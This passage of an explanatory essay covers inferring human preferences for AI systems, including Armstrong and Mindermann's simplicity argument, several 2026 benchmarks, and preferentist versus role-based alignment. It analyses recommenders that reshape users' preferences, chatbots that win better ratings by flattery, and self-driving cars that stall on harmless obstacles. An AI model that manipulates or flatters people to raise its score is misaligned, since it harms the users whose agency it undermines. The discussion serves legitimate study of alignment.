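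The robot can't learn more by watching Ines. If somebody hides the cake and she looks for it, she may want it badly, she may be unusually thorough at getting what she doesn't want, or her habit may include more than it seemed to. Putting her in new environments separated the climb from the coffee, but it doesn't help here, because each pair already correctly predicts what she will do in all of them.

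Any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward, as in the last row of the table. With that planner, Ines's cake-eating is consistent with her wanting nothing except stamps. The triviality argument about machines uses another pair that fits any behaviour, a planner that always chooses the best option and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the machine does.

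A robot that acts on the wrong pair can do a lot of harm. *Regret* is how much more the best action would have been worth to a person than the chosen one. Suppose the robot must either buy cake or throw out what there is, and the right choice is worth 1 to Ines and the wrong one −1. If it picks one and is wrong, its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, the average value is 0, so its expected regret is 1 whether she wants cake or not. That is half the worst case, and the robot cannot guarantee less.

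Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from work that Tom Everitt and others published in 2017. Whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. The bound covers every reward function, however outlandish, so it reveals little about how badly a machine would do on average. But it means a machine that makes no assumptions about planners can't rule out a very bad result.

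### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference can't be relied on to pick out the sensible account of Ines, in which she mostly enjoys cake but sometimes eats more than she would like. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function, and argue as follows.

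1. Applying a planner to a reward function is a simple operation that yields the person's behaviour. A program for any pair that fits her is therefore nearly a program for her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour.
2. A few extra instructions turn a program for her behaviour into a program for the habit pair: "do this whatever the reward", together with a reward of zero.
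3. The habit pair is therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of any pair leaves the behaviour unchanged, and reversal is also simple. The exact reverse of the sensible pair is therefore about as simple as the sensible pair.

Suppose the shortest program for Ines's behaviour takes 1,000 bits and each simple operation takes 20. Then any pair that fits her behaviour takes at least 980 bits, and the habit pair takes at most 1,020. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the habit pair "degenerate". Another degenerate pair makes her perfectly rational and explains everything she does by her wants, so that she wanted to miss the train, burn the toast and forget her sister's birthday. The argument depends on using a programming language in which the operations are short, since in a contrived language any pair could be the shortest.

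They also argue that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify which of Ines's actions are mistakes and how bad each mistake is. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to give the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people have changed their minds about which of two answers was rational after hearing an argument. If the sensible account of Ines took 1,200 bits, a rule that halved an account's weight for every extra bit would favour the habit account by a factor of at least 2¹⁸⁰.

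This last step is a conjecture. One objection is that Ines's wants and her way of choosing presumably caused her behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour may contain them. A search for the simplest account would then find the sensible pair before it reached the degenerate ones. That may well be true of a robot that runs on a planner and a reward function, but it is less clear for a human brain, which may have no separate part corresponding to either. Even if the objection holds, it doesn't rule out the reversed pair, because "choose the worst" takes no more space in a program than "choose the best".

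In the peer reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), where the paper appeared, one reviewer noted that Everitt and his co-authors had already proved the regret result and that the paper's new contribution was the argument about simplicity. The reviewer also wanted more support for the assumption that sensible pairs are complex, but found the authors' explanation convincing. Another objected that the paper had no experiments with people, and argued that existing methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward.

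The result is a problem for inferring preferences but not for physics, although physicists also use simplicity to choose between theories. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so no experiment could distinguish them and an engineer can use either. The choice does matter with preferences, because two accounts of Ines may predict the same behaviour and still lead a robot to do opposite things for her.

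A discussion of the post gives a darker example, in which a machine treats what people do now as a mistake. It might infer that someone who drinks coffee every morning would rather not depend on it, which is plausible. By similar reasoning, it might infer that people want heroin, since they would seek it after trying it, and that they are wrong to avoid it.

### What an observer has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to the philosopher David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. In their comparison, a person's behaviour corresponds to what is, and their reward function to what ought to be. The comparison is a little loose, because what Ines wants is presumably a fact about her. It fits better when someone calls one of her actions a mistake, because that means she ought, by her own standards, to have done something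 else.

They conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions* about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The machine can't learn these from observation alone, so designers have to build them in, or at least decide which evidence it should rely on.

A machine can assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want, but it also needs some idea of the mistakes they typically make. The first assumption alone rules out the explanation that Ines hates cake and always chooses the worst option, yet it favours the explanation that she is perfectly rational and wanted to burn the toast.

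An observer might infer what a person wants more accurately by looking inside the person as well as at what they do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. She matches his bet instead of folding, and either of two desires, exact opposites in this hand, could explain the move. She may want money and think she will probably win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think she will probably lose because he seems so confident.

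If Alice were a program, someone could read the code to see whether it calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that the variable called "cards" really stood for the cards. For a human Alice, someone would first have to find out what corresponds to these variables in her brain. Watching her play when she knew Bob's hand would be easier, but interpreting that behaviour would again depend on assumptions about how people pursue money and love.

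People work out what others want by watching them all the time, and this is the most natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. A friend who sees Ines reach for a third slice and sigh can often tell whether she is enjoying herself. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Since their result applies to people as much as to machines, they conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone. This makes the problem much less hopeless, because a machine could use the same assumptions if someone could state them or find a way for it to acquire them. Language models have presumably learned many of them from human writing, which is full of remarks about what people really wanted and where they went wrong.

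### Learning biases along with preferences

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a machine can learn people's biases instead of having designers specify them. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A machine that wrongly attributed her behaviour to short-sightedness might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

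The researchers simulated people with known biases and rewards, who moved around small grids of good and bad squares. Some were overconfident and took short routes past dangerous squares. Others were too cautious, or could see only nearby rewards. Some gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one, while others foresaw the temptation and took a longer and riskier route to avoid it.

A neural network learned to imitate the planner, and the researchers then worked backwards from the behaviour to the reward function. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. Both versions assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. In one, the researchers also gave the network the person's reward function for some of the tasks. In the other, they also assumed that the person was close to rational.

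Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about biases. The networks of 2019 were small by present standards, so the inaccuracy may be less serious now. Assumptions are still needed, however large the network is.

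### Asking people what they want

The cake example leaves out speech, which is also evidence of what people want. If Ines says she is trying to give up cake, the robot has a reason to stop buying it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, though, speaking is also behaviour, and a planner that always chooses the worst option would have her say the opposite of what she wants. Her words help only if the robot assumes that people are usually sincere and know what they want. This is a good assumption in most conversations, and a robot can learn far more from it than from assuming that people usually choose well, because one sentence can answer a question that years of watching Ines eat cake would leave open.

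Some current methods state such assumptions explicitly. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses earlier conversations to adapt a language model's answers to a particular user, treats the user's satisfaction as something no algorithm can observe directly. It assumes that when users correct the model, they are on average trying to get an answer they will like better. Individual corrections may be careless, so the method looks for a stable direction across many of them. The assumption would fail for a user who often changed requests just to see what would happen.

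A machine also has to ask people what they want. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) imagine someone who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from her current account and leaves her overdrawn.

One study tested open language models on 500 problems from five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and directing satellites. Each model received only some of a simulated person's goals, along with the plan that the person expected the machine to follow. The plan was based on false beliefs about the starting situation. The model had to name all the person's goals, including those it hadn't been given.

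No model asked a question unprompted, although the models had been instructed to answer straight away. Qwen3.5-27B generally did best. In problems about planetary rovers, it found 75% of the hidden goals, and 56% of the time it named all of them without adding any false ones. In the satellite problems, it found 55% of the hidden goals but named exactly the right set only 15% of the time. A partly correct answer may not be much use to the person being helped. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions, which another language model answered in the person's place. This greatly improved the results in some domains.

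Asking questions works less well when a person hasn't yet formed the preference. *ACCORD* (2026) tested five language models on 200 shopping and travel tasks with simulated users. Some users had not mentioned a requirement, such as their shoe size. Others were willing to compromise, or had to settle for an alternative because what they wanted wasn't available. Still others formed a new preference during the conversation. For example, a runner who had never heard of carbon-fibre plates might want them once the assistant mentioned a shoe that had them.

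The strongest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (since overtaken by newer models), satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. The models did worst with unavailable options and newly formed preferences. Telling them to think about what they didn't know about the user made no real difference. A model could not have learned by asking directly whether the runner wanted carbon-fibre plates, because the preference arose from the conversation. If people often construct their preferences this way, a machine may have nothing to discover beforehand.

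### Knowing enough to help

A robot may not need to know everything a person wants. If Ines comes home soaked and shivering, turning on the heating is the right choice under nearly every plausible account of her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound is for the worst conceivable reward function, and a robot that can safely ignore most conceivable reward functions may do well with partial knowledge.

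*AssistanceZero* supports this. Its assistance game is much larger than earlier ones because it takes place in a version of the building game Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. Some help requires very little knowledge of the plan. Almost every house needs a foundation, so the assistant can start digging once the person has marked the outline. Helping with decorations requires much more specific information.

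The assistant's neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to choose an action. This separation was important, because a standard reinforcement learning method that had to learn prediction and action together hardly helped. With a simulated person, the new assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from about 245 to 179.

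Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert, in random order. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving the new assistant 3.1 on average, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. Participants particularly liked how the new assistant learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

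The experiment also provides evidence against the Boltzmann rule as a description of people. The researchers measured how badly several models of human builders predicted real people's actions. One that approximated the Boltzmann rule had an error score of about 12, while models that imitated recorded behaviour scored about 2. The Boltzmann-like builder was also far too efficient, completing 96% of a house in five minutes when people completed 42%. The best assistant was trained with a model that combined imitation with some planning.

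The participants could see the plan of the house as a transparent blueprint, so the assistant had a known correct answer to infer. The experiment shows that a machine can use what it has learned about houses and builders to infer a definite goal from an enormous number of possibilities. It doesn't test the harder case in which a person acts against what she wants or has no blueprint. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) has since proposed learning methods with mathematical guarantees, including for games in which the players communicate. Computing the best joint strategy is still too hard in general.

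*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected daily logs from 42 people over 28 to 44 days, on topics including food, work, exercise and shopping. Each person also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about preferences that the logs didn't state directly, and 54 language models were then tested on predicting the answers.

With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8% on four-option questions, where random guessing would score 25%. Knowing what people in general tend to like therefore added about ten percentage points, which roughly indicates how much shared assumptions can help. The full log raised the average to 47.2%, and the best score from the log alone was 55.0%. Adding a profile of the person to the log raised the average by only another 3.5 points. When the models also received a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, the best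 of them, GPT-6 Astra, reached 73.2%.

About half of the events in the logs were synthetic. Zhang and colleagues added them to fill gaps, and designed some to reflect preferences from the survey. Without the synthetic events, four representative models lost 2 to 11 points when working from the log alone, so realistic scores are probably somewhat lower. The participants were also mostly American.

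The benchmark counts people's own answers as correct by definition. This is a normative assumption, though a reasonable one, since a stranger is unlikely to know better than they do. But if Ines writes that she would rather have fruit, yet eats cake every day, a model that predicts "cake" is marked wrong. The test measures how well a model predicts what people say they prefer, and it can't show whether they are right about their preferences.

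### The same problem for people and machines

Attributing preferences to people is much like attributing goals to machines. A mouse that wants cheese but takes every wrong turn behaves like one that skilfully avoids it, and a person who hates cake but chooses badly behaves like someone who loves it. In both cases, an observer has to separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to language models, estimating their preferences together with the flaws in their decisions. In games, the models earned more for themselves than the preferences estimated from their answers to questions had predicted.

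The parallel fails in several places, one of which is the purpose of attributing goals. In Dennett's intentional stance, people treat a thing as having goals in order to predict it, so two accounts that predict equally well are equally good. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes a different attitude, in which people try to learn each other's preferences in order to satisfy them. For that purpose, two accounts of Ines that predict the same behaviour can differ greatly, since one can lead people to buy cake for her and the other to throw it away.

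People also have similar bodies, similar needs and a lifetime of practice in understanding each other, so some accounts of what Ines wants are far more believable than others before anyone has watched her. People have much less reason to trust such assumptions about a machine, even one that writes like a person. But researchers can copy a machine, run it thousands of times and change its internal states to see what happens. They can't do this to Ines, so in that respect a machine's goals should be easier to establish than her preferences.

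The most important difference for a definition is that people can choose the goal they judge a machine by. A magazine can time kitchen robots and a developer can score a chess program by its wins, regardless of what the machine may be said to want. Nobody can choose what Ines wants in the same way. Two inspectors who disagree about whether her cake-eating is a mistake will disagree about whether a robot that keeps buying cake serves her preferences. If AI means any machine that satisfies people's preferences, they will also disagree about whether the robot is AI.

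## Which preferences count, and whose

Suppose a machine could infer from Ines's behaviour exactly what she would choose in every situation and how much she would care. Two inspectors could still disagree about whether her kitchen robot satisfies her preferences, because "preference" can mean several things. The robot may also change what she wants, and she may share her kitchen with people who want something else.

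### Actual, informed and adaptive preferences

A person's *actual* preferences are the rankings she has now. These can conflict. A smoker who wishes to quit may prefer a cigarette to no cigarette, but also prefer to be someone who doesn't want one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and points out that people act on all four at once. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a similar case. Alice tells her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whether or not the assistant orders the food, it satisfies one of her preferences and frustrates another.

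The wish to quit is a preference about her other preferences, but that alone doesn't mean it should win. Someone who grew up believing that dancing is sinful may wish she didn't want to dance, and few people would want a machine to help her stop.

*Informed* preferences are the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. A man orders soup without knowing that it contains nuts, to which he is allergic. His actual preference is for the soup, but he would choose something else if he knew about the nuts. His informed preference is the better guide for a robot serving him, because the soup would put him in hospital.

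It is harder to say which facts a person must have and how they should be presented. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people liked a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die. Both descriptions gave the same probabilities, so "what she would want if she were informed" may have no single answer. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that nothing in a person's preferences determines what counts as full information, and that whoever uses the idea brings in a judgement from outside. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note the drawback that a researcher has to correct the preferences she observes and so no longer relies on observation alone.

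*Adaptive* preferences are ones people have adjusted to fit what they can get. Suppose a country bars women from university, and a woman there who once longed to be a doctor no longer wants to be one. She knows what doctors do and what the law says, so more information wouldn't change her mind. A machine that keeps her comfortable at home satisfies both her actual preferences and her informed ones, yet many people would say she is missing something she has reason to want. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made such cases a standard objection to measuring how well people's lives go by whether they get what they want.

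Adaptation isn't always suspect. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has also adjusted her wants to her situation, and it would be insulting to tell her that the swimming doesn't count. The two women seem to differ in whether anyone wronged them, but their preference rankings don't show this. Edelman and colleagues similarly point out that people who put their careers before their relationships make the same choices whether they are ambitious or under pressure from others.

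If AI is defined by the satisfaction of preferences, then whether a system counts as AI therefore depends on which kind of preference the definition uses. A robot that brings the smoker a lighter counts as AI if the definition uses her actual preference for the cigarette, but not if it uses her wish to quit.

### When the machine changes what people want

The smoker and the would-be doctor had their preferences before any machine arrived. A recommender can help to create the preferences it then satisfies.

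Suppose Theo likes long documentaries about the sea. There aren't many, so a recommender finds him something he wants on only 40% of evenings. It starts mixing in short clips of strangers arguing, and after two months Theo prefers those. Because the supply of clips is endless, the recommender now pleases him on 95% of evenings.

Theo wants the clips, gets them and regrets nothing, unlike the user who clicks and then wishes he had gone to bed. If a machine is good AI to the extent that it satisfies preferences, this one has more than doubled its score by making Theo easier to please. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong must appeal to something other than his current satisfaction, such as what he used to want or how his wants changed. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system may get very good at meeting desires that it has helped to create,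 strengthen or narrow. Kanwal and Tran conclude that satisfaction alone can't show whether a system respects people's agency or gets its results by shaping what they want.

There is some evidence that platforms can influence people in this way. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. But a change of mood is much less than a change in what someone wants from life.

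Carroll and colleagues, who include Stuart Russell, give the problem an exact form. Their model extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning as follows.

1. At every step the person is in some cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
2. The machine's action affects the world and may also change θ.
3. Each θ has its own reward function, which can score any step, including steps when the person was in a different state.
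4. The designer therefore has to decide which reward function scores which step.

In their main example, a recommender can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob values a day of conspiracy theories at −100 and a day without them at 10. One day of them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values another day of them at 100 and a day without them at −100. If the recommender then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. The totals over ten days are as follows.

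| Who scores the ten days | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on each day | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

A recommender that adds up each day's satisfaction will convert Bob if it plans at least three days ahead. Over two days, converting him is worth −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone is worth 20. Over three days, converting him is worth 100, and leaving him alone is worth 30. Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning score people roughly as in the top row, because they count each click when it happens. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings scores people more as in the bottom row, because people judge an answer after it has affected them, so a chatbot can get better ratings by flattering them.

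Carroll and colleagues prove that this problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. When there are two cognitive states and the change can't be undone, a machine that adds up each day's satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will always change the person if the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run. Making the machine short-sighted doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a machine that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, which pleases people today but makes them distrust the recommendations later.

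Scoring everything by Bob's starting preferences has its own problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine meets him, the machine will keep him one, pulling him back if he begins to drift away. It can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. The assistant should still go on encouraging him forever if it is scored by his original preferences.

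Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, and all of them either reward influence that people would object to or make the machine too cautious to be much use. The most careful rule allows the machine to act only in ways that every possible version of the person would rank at least as high as doing nothing, which in Bob's case means the machine can only do nothing.

Their most damaging example assigns the same rewards as Bob's case to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. A nudge from her AI personal trainer is worth −100 to her now, but it would get her to exercise, and once energetic, she would value further nudges at 100. Many people think the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the rewards can support both judgments, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

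One reply is that the numbers leave out the most important fact about Bob, that he has come to hold false beliefs. His informed preference would be for the recommender to stop, whereas exercise hasn't given Diana any false beliefs. This reply handles Bob's case fairly well, but it doesn't help with Theo, who has no false beliefs about strangers arguing, or with the poet after he has learned what the life is like.

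Kanwal and Tran accept that machines will influence what people want and propose to limit how. They argue that people construct many of their preferences while choosing, so there is often no finished preference for a machine to leave untouched. Their machine would try to improve a person's well-being under several constraints. One limits how much conflict the machine may cause between the person's short-term wants and deeper values. Another requires that the person not look back at the end and wish things had gone differently. Bob the conspiracy theorist would meet that requirement, so it isn't enough on its own, and Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. Someone has to choose a numerical tolerance for each constraint.

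### Three flatmates and one dinner

Most machines affect more than one person. Suppose Ines shares her flat with Omar and Lena, and their kitchen robot can cook only one dinner. Each has a consistent ranking of the possible dinners.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Soup | Curry | Pizza |
| Omar | Curry | Pizza | Soup |
| Lena | Pizza | Soup | Curry |

Ines and Lena prefer soup to curry, so soup beats curry by two votes to one. Ines and Omar prefer curry to pizza, so curry beats pizza. But Omar and Lena prefer pizza to soup, so pizza beats soup. Whatever the robot cooks, two of the three people would have preferred the same other dish. If they vote in rounds, whoever programs the order of the votes determines the result. Starting with soup against curry ends in pizza, and starting with curry against pizza ends in soup.

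The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, doesn't help, since each dish gets three points. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof that training a language model on ratings pooled from many people amounts to using the Borda count.

Rankings leave out how much each person cares. Russell has a similar complaint about elections, in which, as *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?* relates, each voter contributes "one byte of information" every few years. The robot could add up utilities instead. The economist John Harsanyi proved that under certain conditions it must. If every person and the machine have preferences that fit a utility function, and the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the machine's utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

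U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Suppose each flatmate gives 10 to the best dish, 5 to the middle one and 0 to the worst. With equal weights, each dish totals 15. Now suppose Lena's numbers are 30, 15 and 0. Pizza wins with 35, against 25 for soup and 15 for curry. But tripling all of Lena's numbers doesn't change any choice she would make, so even a perfect record of her choices can't show whether she cares three times as much or merely uses smaller units. Harsanyi's theorem requires weights but doesn't determine what they should be. He argued for equal weights, reasoning that someone who might turn out to be any of the people should assign the same probability to being each one. However, equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's numbers use the same units.

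People do make such comparisons sensibly. If one person finds a mask slightly annoying and another would fall seriously ill without it, nearly everyone agrees whose preference matters more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who give this example, say that the comparison needs a justification that utility theory can't provide, but they don't deny that people can make it.

Some preferences are also about harming other people. Suppose Omar has quarrelled with Lena and would get an extra 25 from watching her eat the curry she hates. Curry now wins with a total of 40, so a robot that only adds up preferences would serve Omar's spite. It could ignore every preference about somebody else's life, but then it would also ignore a mother's wish for her child to be well. To count the mother's wish but not Omar's, the robot needs a standard for which desires should count.

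Russell acknowledges these problems in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he writes that the human race is "not a single, rational entity" and describes its members as "nasty, envy-driven, irrational, inconsistent, unstable", among other things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit the book with raising the problems of combining preferences, of antisocial preferences and of preferences that change. Russell regards these as difficulties for the programme to solve, while his critics think they are reasons to aim at something else.

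### Four theses and the case against them

Alignment is the project of making AI systems act according to human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist" and divide that approach into four theses.

1. People's behaviour comes close to maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
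3. A system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of her preferences.
4. A system that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

They argue against the claim about behaviour on the grounds that people's mistakes are too systematic for the Boltzmann rule, which treats mistakes as noise. They would model people as making good use of limited time and attention, and give more weight to choices that someone has thought about for longer. They also deny that everyone has a complete ranking of their options. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither and yet not regard them as equal, since a slightly higher income in the second country wouldn't decide it for her. If so, no utility function represents her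 preferences, and the question of which choice would satisfy them has no answer.

The usual argument that rational agents must have complete rankings is that others could exploit them if they didn't. Suppose the woman swaps her place in the democracy for one in the secure country, since she doesn't prefer either. She then swaps back, but to a slightly worse flat than her original one. Each trade seemed permissible, but together they leave her worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this with a simple policy of never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would remember the better flat and refuse the second trade. Their deeper complaint is that expected utility theory covers how people should pursue their preferences but not which preferences are acceptable, so it doesn't rule out Omar's spite.

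Adaptive and changing preferences are a problem for the thesis about serving one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a reward function is a reasonable target for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people know how to weigh price against quality, but they object to using one for an assistant that accompanies someone for years.

They object to the thesis about many people partly on practical grounds. Optimising everyone's preferences with a central machine would require an intractable calculation, and they believe that no company or government able to build such a machine would have an incentive to make it impartial. They also point out that combining answers is useless when people have answered the wrong question. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, most may say yes, but developers would learn very little from those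 answers about whether the chatbot should do it.

They propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, rather than preferences. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what someone wants and helps with hard choices without pretending that one option is best. A good assistant also lets people's values grow without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. The people a system affects should negotiate its norms.

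They argue that developers already work this way but don't describe it in these terms. Developers mostly ask the people whose ratings train a chatbot which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would like for themselves. People can judge quality without wanting the thing, as a vegetarian can judge which of two steak recipes is better. This seems right, and it means that "preference" in the technical literature often refers to a judgement about quality.

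Roles also help with some of the examples that satisfaction couldn't explain. A large part of a personal trainer's job is encouraging people to exercise when they don't feel like it, but a video recommender's job doesn't include changing people's beliefs about who runs the world. Someone who knows the roles can therefore treat Diana and Bob differently even though their numbers are the same. The flatmates can agree to take turns choosing dinner, which determines what the robot should cook tonight without their having to decide which dinner is best for the three of them.

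Negotiation won't always be so easy, because three people's rankings of three proposed norms can form a cycle, just as their rankings of three dinners can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people will find it easier to agree on norms than on a ranking of every possible outcome, and that where a system hardly affects outsiders, each person can have her own system. This is plausible for choosing dinner but less so for a system that selects which news a country sees.

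### Whether a role needs a purpose

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't define AI, but their proposal suggests defining it as whatever meets the norms of its role. This fails as a test of what counts as AI for the same reason that satisfying preferences did, since it excludes a manipulative recommender and includes a good chair.

It does better as a standard of quality. An inspector can check a machine against a list of norms without finding out what is going on in Theo's head. If the norms forbid changing what people want in order to please them more easily, the recommender that did this to Theo has failed, however content he is, whereas a standard based on satisfaction could not count this as a failure.

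The remaining question is whether anyone can state a role's norms without saying what the role is for. Prohibitions often need no purpose. A machine can obey "Don't lie to the user" without bringing about any particular outcome. But a self-driving car could also obey every rule of the road by never leaving its garage. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes self-driving cars in San Francisco that stalled in the street because something like a plastic bag was blowing in the wind. The cars were following a sensible norm about moving objects, but they were bad at their role because the role is to take people where they want to go.

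The role of assistant depends on goals even more directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help and checking whether it helped her achieve them. Their assistant still has to learn what each user prefers. The norms determine what it should do with that knowledge, such as refusing when the user wants to hurt someone.

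A definition by role can leave out the machine's own goals, but it refers to the user's goals whenever the role is to help, and to the purpose that a society gives the role. That purpose can be bad. A government might want a machine that censors letters, and the machine might meet every norm of a censor's office. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object that the people whose letters it reads never agreed to those norms. This seems a good objection, and it depends on what those people would accept.

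### The preferentist's defence

A defender of preferences can reply that the critics have understood the word too narrowly. Under Russell's principles, preferences cover whole futures, including what kind of person to become. Before the recommender influenced him, Theo could have compared a future in which he watches a few films about the sea with one in which he spends every evening on quarrels and enjoys them. If he would have chosen the films, the recommender frustrated that preference, even if it improved his mood each night. Diana might well say, when calm, that she wants the trainer to nag her, and Bob would say that he does not want to be drawn into conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such preferences about influence only indirectly, and suggest that adding them explicitly may help.

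Another of their theorems also favours the defender. For any rule that scores the whole history of a person and a machine, including how the person's preferences changed, there is an equivalent problem with a single fixed reward function, provided that the machine keeps a record of the history. Changing preferences therefore don't require giving up the idea of a machine that maximises one quantity.

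The defender can add that norms get their authority from people. The flatmates take turns because each of them would rather do that than argue every evening, and people object to the censor because they don't want anyone to read their letters. On this view, role norms are an easy and fairly reliable way to satisfy preferences that nobody could list or add up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree, since they say that preferences are still good evidence of what people value, but they would insist that the norms explain the preferences. Lena may prefer taking turns because it is fair. If so, a machine that records only her preference misses the reason for it and can't predict what she would want when the three of them divide the rent.

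The appeal to whole futures is the best part of the defence, and it answers the claim that manipulation can never count as a failure when success is measured by satisfaction. But people's preferences about whole futures also change over time. A woman who at eighteen ranked every future with children last may want a child more than anything at thirty-five. It would be tyrannical for a machine to hold her to the earlier ranking, but if it always accepted her latest one, it would be free to do to her what the recommender did to Theo. The theorem guarantees that a reward function exists for whatever compromise is right, but it doesn't determine which compromise that is.

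Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, in ways everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of whose wishes count. A designer can aim for the same standard. An inspector who must decide whether a product is AI has a harder job, because two equally good friends of Theo's might disagree about whether to switch the clips off or let him enjoy them.

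## Whether the disagreement is about words or about aims

Two inspectors who examine Theo's recommender might agree about how it learned, what it maximises and what it did to him, and still disagree about whether it is AI. If they disagree only about what the word means, a better definition could end the argument. But they may disagree about which products the law should cover, or about what engineers ought to build. A new definition would not settle that dispute, because they would disagree about the definition too.

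### Banning the word

The philosopher William James told a story about people arguing over whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks round a tree while the squirrel, clinging to the trunk, moves to stay on the opposite side from him. He goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone in the argument was right about where the man and the squirrel were.

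In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means, and he proposes a test for such disputes.

1. Ban the contested word and its synonyms.
2. Ask both sides to state something they still disagree about, where agreeing on it would settle at least part of the original dispute.
3. If they can, the dispute was about more than words, and they can argue about that instead. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

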